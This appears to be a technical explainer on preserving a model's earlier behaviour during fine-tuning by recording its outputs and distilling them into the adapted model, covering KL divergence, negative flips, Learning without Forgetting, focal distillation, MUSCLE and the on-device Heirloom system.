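# Retaining a previous model's outputs on validation data to preserve performance during adaptation

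## What does it mean to preserve a model's earlier performance?

Retaining a previous model's outputs is a technique for updating a machine-learning model without losing what it already does well. Before the update, developers run the existing model on a set of inputs and store its answers. They then train the model to meet the new requirement and to reproduce the stored answers in the same training run. The model before the update is called the previous model, or teacher, and the model being trained is called the adapted model, or student.

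The technique addresses a problem that researchers call forgetting, or catastrophic forgetting. A company that teaches an image classifier a new category, or adapts a language model to its own documents, often finds that the new version is worse at things the earlier version did correctly. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) defines forgetting as a drop in performance on data or tasks the model learned earlier, caused by training on new data.

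### What a model outputs

A classifier assigns each input a label from a fixed list. It first computes a raw score, called a logit, for each label. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Suppose a mail filter computes a logit of 1.39 for "spam" and 0 for "not spam". Since e^1.39 is about 4 and e^0 is 1, the probabilities are 4/5 and 1/5, or 0.80 and 0.20. The filter chooses the label with the higher probability, "spam".

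Converting logits to probabilities discards information, as does converting probabilities to a label. Adding the same number to both logits leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the probabilities do not determine the logits. The label does not show whether the probability behind it was 0.80 or 0.51.

A language model repeats this calculation for each token it generates. Tokens are words or pieces of words, and they serve as the model's "labels". Its vocabulary may hold more than 100,000 of them. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one and adds it to the text. If the software picks at random in proportion to the probabilities, the same question can produce different answers. Developers who want a record of the previous model can therefore store its labels, probabilities, logits or generated text.

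### Why training on new data changes other answers

A model's outputs depend on its parameters, which are adjustable numbers, often billions of them. At each training step, the program measures the error on a few examples and slightly adjusts each parameter in the direction that reduces that error. Fine-tuning continues this process on an already trained model, usually with a much smaller set of examples for a new task. Because each parameter affects the outputs for many inputs, a step that corrects one answer can also change others.

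Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, derives the size of this side effect. After one small training step on an example, the change in the model's log-probabilities on some other input is approximately

−η × A × K × G

Here η is the step size, and G is the gap between the model's prediction and the correct answer on the example it trained on. K measures how much the outputs on the two inputs depend on the same parameters in the same way. A is a rescaling that depends on the current prediction for the other input. When K is close to zero, the prediction for the other input barely changes, however large G is. Ren demonstrates this with a network that reads handwritten digits. One training step on a picture of a "4" also raised the probability of "4" for a picture of a "9", which looks similar, but had almost no effect on the prediction for a "0".

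Inputs that seem unrelated to a person can still overlap in this sense in a language model. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) taught models invented facts about the locations of invented places. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", a blend of Bergamo and Pasadena. After learning that Bergadena is in Greece, a model began to make mistakes about real cities such as Milan. Other places had random codes for names. With a million invented facts, accuracy on facts the model had known before fell by 39 percentage points for the realistic names and by at most 4 for the codes.

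The researchers also tried names that mixed the two, with 10,000 facts of each kind. The loss was 2.1 points for pure codes, 3.8 and 7.2 for the mixtures, and 10.3 for fully realistic names. The loss was greater the more closely the untouched model's internal representations of the names resembled those of real cities. The main results come from a small model, with 1.5 billion parameters, but Kaplan and colleagues found the same trends at 7 and 8 billion. The amount of new data is therefore a poor guide to the damage an update will do, and a better one is the overlap between new and old material, although this is hard to see by reading the data.

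### Training, validation and test sets

Developers normally divide their examples into three sets. They use the training set to change the model's parameters, the validation set to make choices such as the step size or when to stop training, and the test set only to measure performance at the end. They don't change the parameters using the validation set or the test set, because a model can fit the peculiarities of the examples it trains on, and its score on them then overstates its score on new inputs. Picking the best of many candidates by validation score causes the same error to a lesser degree, so developers keep the test set out of those choices too.

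When developers record the previous model's outputs on held-out validation inputs and train the adapted model to match them, the validation set becomes training data, and agreement on it is no longer an independent measurement. If the two models agree on 99% of the validation inputs, the adapted model may have kept its old behaviour in general, or it may have fitted those particular inputs. Developers can tell which only by running both models on a separate test set.

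In experiments on text classifiers, Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021, *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*) penalised the new model for departing from the previous model's outputs on the training set. They then used a different set to count the examples that the previous model had classified correctly and the new model got wrong.

### Distillation and KL divergence

Training one model to reproduce another model's outputs is called distillation. The name comes from Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, who wanted to compress a large model, or a group of models, into a smaller one that could be deployed with less computation. They argued that the probabilities a model gives to wrong answers contain much of what it has learned. For example, an image classifier may give a picture of a BMW a tiny probability of being a garbage truck, but that probability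 is still many times larger than the one for a carrot, and the label "BMW" alone doesn't include this information.

One of their experiments shows how much such probabilities can carry. They distilled a digit-reading network into a smaller one, and left every picture of a "3" out of the transfer set, the inputs on which the small network learned to match the large one. The small network had never seen a 3, yet after a single correction to its overall tendency to answer "3" it recognised 98.6% of the threes in the test set. It had learned about them from the small probabilities of "3" that the teacher gave to other digits. (The researchers chose the size of the correction to give the best test result, so the figure is somewhat flattering.)

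When the aim is to preserve performance, the teacher is an earlier version of the student, and the usual term is self-distillation. Training then needs a number for how far apart the two versions' outputs are. The standard choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For the previous model's probabilities p and the adapted model's probabilities q, it is

KL(p‖q) = sum over all labels of p × ln(p/q)

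In the mail filter example, the previous model gave 0.80 to "spam" and 0.20 to "not spam". If the adapted model gives 0.60 and 0.40, the divergence is 0.80 × ln(0.80/0.60) + 0.20 × ln(0.20/0.40), or 0.230 − 0.139, which is about 0.09. If the adapted model gave 0.45 and 0.55 instead, the divergence would be about 0.26, and the label would also change. The divergence is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are equal. It also depends on the order of the two models, so swapping p and q in the first case gives about 0.10.

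### Same score, same correct answers, same outputs

"Preserving performance" can mean three different things, and a method that achieves one may miss the others.

- **The same average score.** The adapted model gets at least as many of the old items right as the previous model did.
- **No negative flips.** A negative flip is an item that the previous model got right and the adapted model gets wrong. The adapted model may repair old mistakes but may not add new ones.
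- **The same outputs.** The adapted model gives the answer the previous model gave, right or wrong. In the strictest version it gives the same probabilities.

Suppose the previous model answers 900 of 1,000 items correctly. The adapted model corrects 60 of the previous model's errors but gets 40 items wrong that the previous model got right. Accuracy still rises by two percentage points, to 92%.

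| | Adapted model right | Adapted model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous model right | 860 | 40 | 900 |
| Previous model wrong | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Total | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |

The update passes the first requirement and fails the second on 40 items. It fails the third on at least 100 items, because correcting an old error also changes the answer. The count could reach 140, since the models may give different wrong answers on the 40 items they both get wrong. In *Churn Reduction via Distillation*, Jiang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2021) define churn as the share of inputs on which the two models disagree, which here is between 10% and 14%. This share is awkward to minimise directly, so they also define a smooth version that averages a divergence, such as KL, over the inputs.

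Researchers report negative flips in two ways. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) divides them by all items, which gives 40/1,000, or 4%. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) divides them by the items the previous model got right, which gives 40/900, or 4.4%. The two rates are close here because the previous model got most items right, but they differ widely on hard material. When Sheng and Lu compared the open language models Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 on 3,000 difficult multiple-choice questions, accuracy rose by 2.1 points, but 365 of the 1,245 previously correct answers became wrong. That is 29.3% of the previously correct answers and 12.2% of all questions. On school-level arithmetic problems, the same update made only 31 of 1,196 correct answers wrong, or 2.6%.

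An unchanged average score is not evidence that a model's behaviour has stayed the same, because two models can reach the same score with different answers. Yan and colleagues compared two image classifiers that had the same design and training data and differed only in their random starting parameters. Both were right on 78.3% of the images, but they disagreed on 10.4%. Xie and colleagues found the same effect in text classification. Across four tasks, changing only the random seed produced negative flips, where the old model was right and the new one is wrong, on 2.3% to 4.2% of items. In one switch to a larger model, the negative flips were about eight times the gain in accuracy. These comparisons involve separately trained models, so they do not measure forgetting in fine-tuning.

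KL divergence has the opposite weakness, because it increases with changes of every kind, including improvements. On multiple-choice questions that the previous model had answered correctly, Sheng and Lu found that an answer the update broke had a larger divergence than one that stayed correct in 90% to 99% of random pairings, depending on the update. When they included questions the previous model had got wrong, the figure dropped to between 64% and 75%, because correcting an answer also changes the probabilities. A method that pushes KL divergence to zero therefore preserves the previous model's mistakes along with its correct answers, so some methods aimed at negative flips weight the two differently.

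A raw count of negative flips in generated text is a rough estimate, because a single answer from a language model may be partly luck. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, drew ten answers per question from Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 and counted only changes too large to attribute to chance. The average score rose by 1.6 points. More than half of the questions were at the floor or ceiling of the scale, and among the rest 34% improved and 28% got worse. Comparing one answer from each version would have missed 42% of the real changes and wrongly flagged 25% of the unchanged questions as changed.

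### Why broken answers matter, and the basic remedy

Software engineers use the word regression for something that worked before an update and fails after it. Users notice regressions more than average performance. Yan and colleagues give the example of someone whose photo software starts to mislabel old pictures, which looks like a step backward even if total errors have fallen. According to *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025), any regression can also disrupt the processing steps that come after the model. Those steps can be disrupted even when no label changes. If a mail program deletes messages whose spam probability exceeds 0.75, a message that shifts from 0.80 to 0.60, as in the calculation above, is no longer deleted, although both versions of the model label it "spam".

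Jiang and colleagues note that needless disagreement between the old and new models also makes every launch more expensive, because live trials before release often need people to judge the cases where the two differ. The problem also occurs when a separately trained model replaces the old one. *RAGFlip* (2026) studies this kind of replacement for search components and counts the individual queries that get worse.

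The remedy is to make the previous model's outputs part of the training objective. In its simplest form, the adapted model minimises

error on the new task + λ × average KL divergence from the recorded outputs

When the weight λ is zero, this is ordinary fine-tuning. As λ grows, the adapted model stays closer to the previous one on the recorded inputs and is less able to learn anything that conflicts with it. The second term requires only inputs and the previous model's outputs on them, so developers can use it even when the original training data is gone or the new inputs are unlabelled. Li and Hoiem's Learning without Forgetting (2016) is the best-known early version of this method.

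## How are the old outputs recorded and taught to the new model?

Training on the combined objective is one step in a longer procedure:

1. Developers choose inputs on which they want to keep the previous model's behaviour.
2. They run the previous model once on each input and store its outputs. After that they can delete the model or move it out of memory.
3. They start the adapted model as a copy of the previous one and add whatever the new task needs, such as outputs for new labels.
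4. They train the adapted model to reduce the new-task error plus λ times the average divergence from the stored outputs.
5. They repeat step 4 with several values of λ and choose one, judging each run on examples that it did not train on.
6. They measure the chosen model on a test set that they have not used in any earlier step, with examples of both the old task and the new one.

The weight λ sets how much divergence from the recorded outputs counts against a model. Suppose model A has an error of 0.30 on the new task and an average divergence of 0.09, while model B has an error of 0.35 and a divergence of 0.02. With λ = 0.5, the totals (error plus λ times divergence) are 0.345 for A and 0.360 for B, so training favours A. With λ = 1, they are 0.39 and 0.37, so training favours B. The right value of λ depends on which model the developers prefer.

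### Learning without Forgetting

Li and Hoiem (2016) set out this procedure for image classifiers in *Learning without Forgetting*. To teach a trained network a new task when its original training images were no longer available, perhaps because nobody had kept them or because another company owned them, they recorded the old network's outputs on the new task's images. If the old network recognises 1,000 kinds of object and the new task is to tell bird species apart, the old network produces its usual 1,000 probabilities for each bird photograph. Many of the old labels won't fit the picture, but the probabilities still show how the network responds to it.

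The network consists of shared layers, which all tasks use, and a separate output layer for each task. Li and Hoiem add an output layer with random weights for the new task and then train in two stages. In the first, called the warm-up, they freeze everything else and train only the new output layer until it stops improving. In the second they train all the layers together. For each image the loss is

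loss = −ln(probability of the correct new label) + λ × L_old + a small penalty on large weights

L_old = −(sum over the old labels of p′ × ln q′)

Here p′ comes from the recorded probabilities and q′ from the network's current ones. L_old equals the KL divergence between p′ and q′ plus a term that depends only on the recorded probabilities, so minimising either has the same effect on the network.

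Li and Hoiem adjust both sets of probabilities with a "temperature" T before comparing them, and the dash marks denote the adjusted values. They raise each probability to the power 1/T and divide by the sum of the results. With T = 2, recorded probabilities of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) have square roots of about 0.837, 0.447 and 0.316, which add up to 1.600, so the adjusted values are about (0.52, 0.28, 0.20). The least likely label now has about twice its original weight. This gives more influence in training to the small probabilities, which reflect the similarities the old network learned. Because the adjustment applies to both sides, the loss is still lowest when the two models agree exactly.

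Li and Hoiem chose T = 2 by trying several values on held-out data, and they set λ to 1 in most experiments. Measuring departure from the old outputs with ordinary cross-entropy or simple differences between the probabilities did only slightly worse. Penalising changes to the network's parameters instead of its outputs made a bigger difference, giving a worse trade-off between the two tasks. Li and Hoiem suggest that many small parameter changes can add up to a large change in the outputs.

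The warm-up matters less when the loss includes the recorded outputs. A new output layer with random weights makes large errors at first, and without a warm-up these errors also disturb the shared layers. When Li and Hoiem fine-tuned an ImageNet classifier on bird species without the recorded outputs, its accuracy on ImageNet, the old task, was 50.9% with a warm-up and 42.5% without one. With the recorded outputs in the loss, accuracy was 54.7% with a warm-up and 53.5% without one.

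### Results by task similarity

Li and Hoiem compared their method with ordinary fine-tuning and with joint training, which uses the old images and labels alongside the new ones and so shows roughly what is possible when nothing is missing. The network, AlexNet, scored about 57% on ImageNet before any adaptation. Its ImageNet accuracy afterwards was:

| New task | Fine-tuning | Learning without Forgetting | Joint training |
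|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (VOC) | 55.3% | 56.2% | 56.9% |
| Indoor scenes | 53.9% | 55.9% | 56.4% |
| Bird species | 50.9% | 54.7% | 55.3% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 47.0% | 49.8% | 57.0% |

The recorded outputs prevented between half and three-fifths of the loss that fine-tuning caused on the photographic tasks, but little more than a quarter on handwritten digits. Joint training shows that the network had the capacity for both tasks, so the inputs were the problem. Pictures of digits provide very little information about how a network distinguishes dogs from furniture. Every version of this technique works less well when the inputs differ from those in later use.

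Li and Hoiem chose the number of training passes by looking only at new-task performance, so a developer who cared more about the old task could probably improve on these figures. However, the method lost more old-task accuracy with VGG, a deeper and stronger network. After VGG learned the bird species, its ImageNet accuracy fell from about 69% to 60.6% with this method, 50.7% with fine-tuning, and 68.6% with joint training.

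In experiments that added new tasks one after another, the latest network's outputs on the new images were recorded at each step for all the earlier tasks. The teacher for the original task was then a network that had already drifted from the original, and the student copied that drift. Old-task accuracy fell more slowly than under fine-tuning, but it dropped below that of joint training as the tasks accumulated.

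Later researchers often cited the method as one that breaks down over long sequences of tasks. Oren and Wolf (2021), in *In Defense of the Learning Without Forgetting for Task Incremental Learning*, traced much of this reputation to the networks used. They split a dataset of small images into 40 tasks of five labels each and kept T = 2 and λ = 1, with no warm-up. An AlexNet-style network with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, ended with an average accuracy of 25.0% across the tasks. Without dropout it reached 66.9%. A wider, more modern network that also trained on randomly shifted, flipped and recoloured images reached 78.6%, compared with 86.7% for joint training. Dropout hurts because a different random part of the student is matched to the record each time. However, all 40 tasks came from the same collection, and the network was told which task each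 test image belonged to. Oren and Wolf note that matching outputs no longer protects the old task when the two tasks' inputs are very dissimilar.

Li and Hoiem proposed, as future work, keeping a set of unlabelled images that represent the earlier tasks. Recording the old model's outputs on a held-out validation set puts this into practice, so preserving performance no longer depends on the new task's inputs resembling the old ones.

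### What to store

Storage is rarely a problem for a classifier. Scores for a thousand labels at 2 bytes each take 2,000 bytes per input, so the record for 50,000 images fits in 100 MB. Developers can therefore keep every logit or probability instead of just the top label. It makes little difference which they keep, since either can be converted to probabilities at any temperature later, although very small probabilities may round to zero at low precision.

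A language model produces a full set of scores at every token of a text, and the record grows accordingly. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *The Gradient That Top-k Distillation Never Computes*, give the sizes for Qwen3-8B, an open model with a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens. At 2 bytes a score, one position takes 303,872 bytes. If developers keep only the highest scores, each one takes 6 bytes, 2 for the score and 4 for the number that identifies the token. For a modest validation set of 500,000 tokens, the totals are:

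| What is stored | Bytes per token | Total | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text alone | 4 | 2 MB | How likely the model found each token, and all the alternatives |
| Top 20 scores with token numbers | 120 | 60 MB | Everything outside the top 20 |
| The model's last internal state | 8,192 | 4.1 GB | Nothing, if the old output layer is still available |
| All scores | 303,872 | 152 GB | Nothing |

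Storing only the top 20 scores takes about 1/2,500 of the space needed to store all of them. A full record is impractical at the scale of pre-training. In *Sparse Logit Sampling*, Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues (2025) estimate that it would take 128 petabytes for a trillion tokens of Llama 3 output.

Storing only the text takes the least storage and works for any model that can write an answer, but a student trained only on stored text can still make mistakes when it has to continue its own. Keeping only the top scores is a common compromise, but it can make the student more confident than its teacher. Take the probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) again, and suppose developers keep only the top two, which add up to 0.9. If training treats the missing token's probability as zero, the loss is lowest when the student gives the other two probabilities of 0.7/0.9 ≈ 0.78 and 0.2/0.9 ≈ 0.22.

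Anshumann and colleagues measured the effect of keeping only the teacher's top probabilities by training small language models from scratch with a larger one as teacher. The students' prediction error was 2.75 with the teacher's full probabilities, 2.81 with no teacher, and 2.87 with only the top 12 probabilities. Students needed about the top 300 to come close to the full-probability result, with an error of 2.76. The gap between the students' confidence and their accuracy also grew, from 0.7% with the full probabilities to 4.7% with the top 12.

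Other developers rescale both models' top probabilities so that each set adds up to 1, and compare only those. This removes the pressure towards overconfidence but doesn't constrain the rest of the distribution. In the example, a student with probabilities (0.35, 0.10, 0.55) would have a loss of zero, because 0.35 and 0.10 are in the same ratio as 0.7 and 0.2, even though the student gives its highest probability to the token the teacher gave its lowest. Khanbayov and Kurban prove that this loss does not influence the total probability outside the stored set. In one of their experiments, with 256 stored scores, the teacher placed 2.2% of its probability outside the set. The student trained with this loss placed 7.8% there, and a student trained on the full record placed 4.7%. Adding ordinary training on the text itself reduced the 7.8% to 5.4%.

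Developers who store only the most likely tokens can partly correct the record by adding one number per position, the total probability of all the other tokens, and training the student to match that too. With 50 stored tokens, Anshumann and colleagues found that this closed 59% of the gap between training without a teacher and training on the full record, compared with 5% for the top 50 tokens alone. They propose instead storing a random sample of tokens, drawn in proportion to the teacher's probabilities. The sample occasionally includes unlikely tokens, and the record is correct on average. About 12 different tokens per position were enough to match the full record's error of 2.75.

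A third remedy is to store the model's last internal state, from which its output layer can recompute every score. This suits retention particularly well because the teacher is the developers' own earlier model, so they already have its output layer.

Some recent results suggest that a much smaller record is enough. Ghita and Desai (2026), in *Effective Teacher Support for Reasoning Distillation*, trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to match a 4-billion-parameter one on worked reasoning. With only the teacher's top 15 scores, the student got 47.7% on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, against 47.4% with all 151,936, though it agreed less closely with the teacher's full probabilities. In another model family, Nemotron, the top 131 scores were enough, but students trained on the top 13 or 26 could not be evaluated because they failed to produce the marker that ends the reasoning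 and begins the answer.

The results conflict less than they seem to. Ghita and Desai started from students that could already write and had them pick the most likely token at every step, so the test score depended only on which token ranked first. A short list is probably enough for developers who want to keep the same score, provided that they check for rare but essential tokens such as the end-of-reasoning marker, but keeping the same probabilities requires one of the repairs.

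Training on stored outputs also takes less memory and time than running the old model alongside the new one. Ryskulov, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Knowledge Distillation for LLMs*, tested this with an 8-billion-parameter teacher, storing its top 100 tokens at each position. Training loss was almost the same, while memory use fell from about 103 to 78 GB and the time per step from 25.9 to 18.5 seconds. Developers can also reuse the stored outputs in any number of runs, for example to try several values of λ.

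### Heirloom: moving a personalised model to a new base

*Heirloom* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) applies the procedure on a phone, which has too little memory to hold the old and new models together. The system trains personal adapters, which are small sets of additional weights (about 35 MB in one case) that change the behaviour of a much larger base model without altering it. The phone's vendor supplies the base model and a general adapter for a task such as tagging films, and the phone then trains the adapter further on its owner's choices.

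When the vendor replaces the base model, the personal adapter stops working. Qwen3.5-2B, for example, has 24 layers where Qwen3-1.7B had 28, and most of its layers have a different internal design. Even when an update kept the design and changed only the weights, copying the old adapter to the new model lowered accuracy by 7.2 points and made 23% of the previously correct answers wrong. The phone could train a new adapter from the owner's history only if it had kept a record of everything the owner chose.

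Heirloom uses the old personalised model as the teacher instead. In the first phase, the phone runs this model over a set of film descriptions, stores the outputs and unloads the model. In the second phase, it loads the new base model with the vendor's new adapter and trains that adapter to match the stored outputs. The objective has no new-task term, because the only new requirement is that the adapter work on a different base model.

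The old and new models have different vocabularies, of about 152,000 and 248,000 tokens for Qwen, so their token scores can't be compared directly. Chen and colleagues therefore compare probabilities for the task's labels. For each of the 15 film tags, the phone takes the old model's score for the tag's first token, then applies softmax to the 15 scores. The new model does the same with its own tokens, and training reduces the KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities. If two tags begin with the same token, the comparison uses the first token that differs. The record takes 30 bytes per film, or under 4 KB for 128 films. When the answer is free text, such as a headline, the old model writes it and the new model trains on that text.

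#### Which inputs to use

The phone may still have the film descriptions the owner once tagged, even if it has deleted the tags. If not, it can use 512 public descriptions from the vendor or have the new base model generate 512. Chen and colleagues tested all three sources on 19 people with 92 to 251 films each, training on three-quarters of each person's films and testing on the rest. In the table, the number in brackets is the rate of negative flips among the old model's correct answers.

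| | Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3.5-2B | Qwen3-4B to Qwen3.5-4B | Phi-3.5-mini to Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old personalised model | 54.3% | 58.9% | 57.0% |
| Vendor's new adapter, not personalised | 38.9% (47%) | 46.7% (38%) | 43.3% (38%) |
| Retraining on the owner's inputs and labels | 56.7% (21%) | 61.2% (15%) | 57.2% (17%) |
| Heirloom, stored inputs | 56.2% (14%) | 59.5% (15%) | 56.7% (13%) |
| Heirloom, public inputs | 53.8% (14%) | 58.0% (13%) | 55.1% (13%) |
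| Heirloom, self-generated inputs | 53.1% (16%) | 56.7% (15%) | 54.9% (15%) |

With stored inputs, Heirloom came within 1.7 points of retraining on the real labels and turned fewer correct answers into wrong ones in two of the three upgrades. Retraining corrected more of the old model's mistakes. The comparison is imprecise because it includes only 19 people. For the 4B upgrade, the 95% interval runs from 3.8 points worse than retraining to 0.1 points better.

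Most of the benefit comes from using the old personalised model as the teacher. When Chen and colleagues instead recorded the outputs of the old base model with the vendor's general adapter, on the same films, the new model's accuracy ended 10.6 to 15.0 points below that of the old personalised model. Recording full probabilities rather than only the top tag also improved accuracy, by 1.8 to 3.3 points.

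The old model trained on the stored films, so its answers reproduce the owner's original tags for them more closely than they would for a true held-out set. This helps accuracy, but it also means that deleting the tags protects less than it appears to, since anyone with the old model and the films could recover many of them.

The number of inputs also matters. A second task was to predict the star rating a person would give a product, with 450 training reviews for each of 100 people. The old model scored 73.8%. Heirloom scored 72.9% with 128 of each person's reviews and 74.5% with all 450, while retraining with labels scored 75.1%. On headlines, where the recorded outputs were only text, Heirloom roughly kept the old model's quality, while retraining on the owner's headlines improved on it.

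#### When to stop training

Without labels, the phone cannot use accuracy to decide how long to train. Agreement on the training inputs doesn't help either, because it tends to keep improving with more training. Heirloom sets aside a fifth of the inputs, measures the divergence on them after 2, 4, 8 and 16 passes through the rest, and picks the number of passes with the lowest divergence. It then trains a new adapter on all the inputs for that many passes. On film tagging, the adapter scored within 0.9 points of the best score Chen and colleagues could get by choosing the training length from the test results.

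The check chooses the number of passes less reliably when there is little data. For headlines with 128 stored inputs, it picked one pass for most people in the 2B upgrade, although two passes gave better headlines. For film tagging with stored inputs, always using eight passes worked about as well as choosing the number, and avoided the extra run.

#### Time and battery

On a OnePlus 15 phone, moving to the 4B model with eight passes over 83 stored films, the typical number, took 38 minutes and 20% of the battery. Recording the old outputs took only a minute and a half of that time. Retraining with labels took only 10 minutes and about 5% of the battery, mainly because it needed two passes instead of eight. For the 2B upgrade, where both methods used eight passes, they took 21 and 20 minutes and each used just under 9% of the battery.

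The two-phase design was necessary for the larger model because the phone had 2.2 GB of memory left while training the new adapter, and the old base model's weights alone take 3.9 GB.

The phone has to do far more work if it keeps no history. Four passes over 512 public descriptions took about two hours and 60% of the battery, and self-generated descriptions took slightly more. If the phone also had to choose the training length, using the public descriptions would take an estimated 14.8 hours, longer than an overnight charge.

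## Should the new model copy the old one's mistakes?

Developers adapt a model to change some of its answers, but a penalty for departing from the recorded outputs discourages changes to wrong and outdated answers as strongly as changes to correct ones.

Suppose a retailer uses a classifier to sort refund requests into "approve", "refuse" and "refer to staff". Customers used to have 30 days to return goods, and the retailer extends this to 60. For a request made on day 45, the previous model gave "refuse" a probability of 0.90 and the other two labels 0.05 each, but the correct label is now "approve". If the adapted model can fit this request exactly, the combined loss is lowest when each label's probability is

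(label + λ × recorded probability) / (1 + λ)

where "label" is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the others. With λ = 1, "approve" gets 1.05/2, or about 0.53, and "refuse" gets 0.45, so the new rule narrowly wins. With λ = 2, "approve" gets 0.37 and "refuse" gets 0.60, and the customer receives the old answer. The switch happens at a λ of about 1.18, which may be lower than the value developers need to protect everything else.

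Three research groups tried keeping only the old model's correct outputs so that the new model wouldn't copy its mistakes. Each found that this prevented fewer negative flips than matching all the outputs.

### Giving correct answers more weight

Yan and colleagues proposed a compromise called focal distillation. It matches every output but gives more weight to items that the previous model got right:

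loss = error on the labels + λ × sum over items of (α + β × c) × D

Here c is 1 if the previous model classified the item correctly and 0 otherwise. D is the distance between the two models' outputs, either a KL divergence or half the squared difference between their logits. The KL version reduced negative flips only at a very high temperature, around 100, where it behaves much like the logit version.

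To choose the weights, Yan and colleagues trained the same image classifier twice on ImageNet from different random starting parameters, and treated the second model as an update of the first. The first model had an error rate of 30.2%. The table gives negative flips as a share of all test images.

| Weight on items the previous model got wrong | Weight on items it got right | Error | Negative flips |
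|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 30.3% | 6.44% |
| 0 | 1 | 31.5% | 5.25% |
| 1 | 1 | 31.1% | 3.90% |
| 1 | 2 | 30.6% | 2.75% |
| 1 | 6 | 30.5% | 2.35% |
| 1 | 11 | 30.4% | 2.39% |
| 1 | 21 | 33.6% | 6.94% |

The second and third rows differ only in whether the loss includes the items the previous model got wrong. Including them cut negative flips from 5.25% to 3.90%. Yan and colleagues conclude that the new model has to learn the old one's behaviour from all the items. Even when the old model's answer is wrong, its probabilities show which labels it treated as similar.

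Using the previous model's recorded outputs matters more than giving extra weight to the labels of items it got right. When Yan and colleagues used the extra weight alone, negative flips fell only to 5.72%. On a second dataset, of plants and animals, they rose from 7.8% to 11.1%.

Focal distillation helps less when the update adds new categories. In a switch to a larger network, it reduced negative flips from 4.9% to 2.9% but raised the error rate by half a percentage point. When the number of categories grew from 500 to 1,000, it reduced negative flips only from 8.1% to 7.1%.

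### Matching only where the old model is still better

Xie and colleagues compared several sets of items on which to match the new model to the previous one. The models classified whether two sentences mean the same thing, and the previous model was right on 86.0% of the test pairs. They updated it to either a model of the same size or a larger one.

| Outputs matched on | Same size: accuracy | Same size: negative flips | Larger: accuracy | Larger: negative flips |
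|---|---|---|---|---|
| No items | 86.0% | 4.17% | 87.8% | 5.88% |
| All training items | 87.3% | 2.94% | 88.7% | 3.68% |
| Items the old model got right | 87.0% | 3.92% | 88.5% | 4.90% |
| Items where the old model still beats the new one | 87.0% | 1.72% | 88.7% | 2.45% |

In the last row, the penalty applies only while the new model gives the correct label a lower probability than the old model did. This rule differs from "keep the correct answers" in two ways. If the old model gave the correct label 0.40 and the new model gives it 0.30, the penalty applies even though the old answer may have been wrong. If the old model gave it 0.60 and the new one gives it 0.90, the penalty does not apply, because pulling the new model back to 0.60 would not help.

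The rule is sensible, but the evidence for it is limited. The test set has only about 400 pairs, so the difference between 2.94% and 1.72% is about five pairs. Xie and colleagues also suggest letting users supply a set of high-stakes examples to preserve, but they did not test this.

Both selection rules need correct labels for the recorded inputs. Developers who have only unlabelled inputs can't tell which old outputs were right, so they must match all of them or select in some other way.

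### MUSCLE: choosing token by token

Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) applied selection to language models in *MUSCLE*. They studied what happens when a developer replaces one base model with another, such as Llama 1 with Llama 2, and retrains the adapter for a particular task. They then trained an additional adapter, called a "compatibility adapter", which starts as a copy of the new task adapter and learns from both task models.

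At each token of the training text, the method checks whether the adapter's most likely token is the correct one. If it is, the loss is the KL divergence from the new task model; otherwise, it is the KL divergence from the old model. The adapter gets different tokens right as training proceeds, so developers who want to store the models' outputs in advance have to record both models' outputs at every token.

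On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning with two possible answers, the ordinary update from Llama 1 to Llama 2 left accuracy at about 75% but broke answers on 11.6% of the questions. Echterhoff and colleagues compared three rules for when to match the old model:

| Match the old model | Accuracy | Negative flips |
|---|---|---|
| Never (ordinary update) | 74.8% | 11.6% |
| Where the old model is right | 76.4% | 9.3% |
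| Everywhere | 76.9% | 8.6% |
| Where the adapter is wrong | 79.3% | 7.6% |

Again, matching only the old model's correct outputs did worse than matching all of them. The best rule resembles the one that worked for Xie and colleagues, since both depend on where the new model performs poorly.

The gains were largest when the old and new models were about equally accurate. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a text, negative flips fell by 41% for the Llama update but rose from 3.1% to 3.3% when Phi 2, a much better model, replaced Phi 1.5. On school-level arithmetic, Phi 1 solved only 3% of the problems, so it had little worth preserving, and an update from it lost three points of accuracy and prevented almost no negative flips.

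Llama's accuracy on HellaSwag rose by 6.6 points. Echterhoff and colleagues suggest that the adapter combines what the two task models know. A model that makes fewer errors of every kind will also have fewer negative flips, so part of the fall in negative flips comes from general improvement rather than closer agreement with the old model.

The method is designed to copy some mistakes. When both the adapter and the old model are wrong, training moves the adapter towards the old model's wrong answer. Echterhoff and colleagues argue that this can help users, who learn where a model fails and find ways around it. A different mistake in the same place would make those workarounds useless. This argument applies to errors that users have noticed and can live with, not to harmful biases. The researchers acknowledge that their method might pass on such biases, but they did not study whether it does.

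### Making room for new categories

Focal distillation has trouble with new categories because they compete with the old ones. If a classifier that knows cats also has to learn dogs, it will mistake some cats for dogs in pictures it used to label correctly. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* counters this by adding a constant k to the logits of all the new categories during training and removing it afterwards.

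If a model gives a picture of a cat a logit of 2 for "cat" and 1 for "dog", the probability of "cat" is 0.73. Adding a constant k = 1.5 to the "dog" logit during training raises it to 2.5 and lowers the probability of "cat" to 0.38, so the loss pushes the model to widen the gap between the two logits much more. When developers remove the constant, the old category, "cat", keeps the wider gap.

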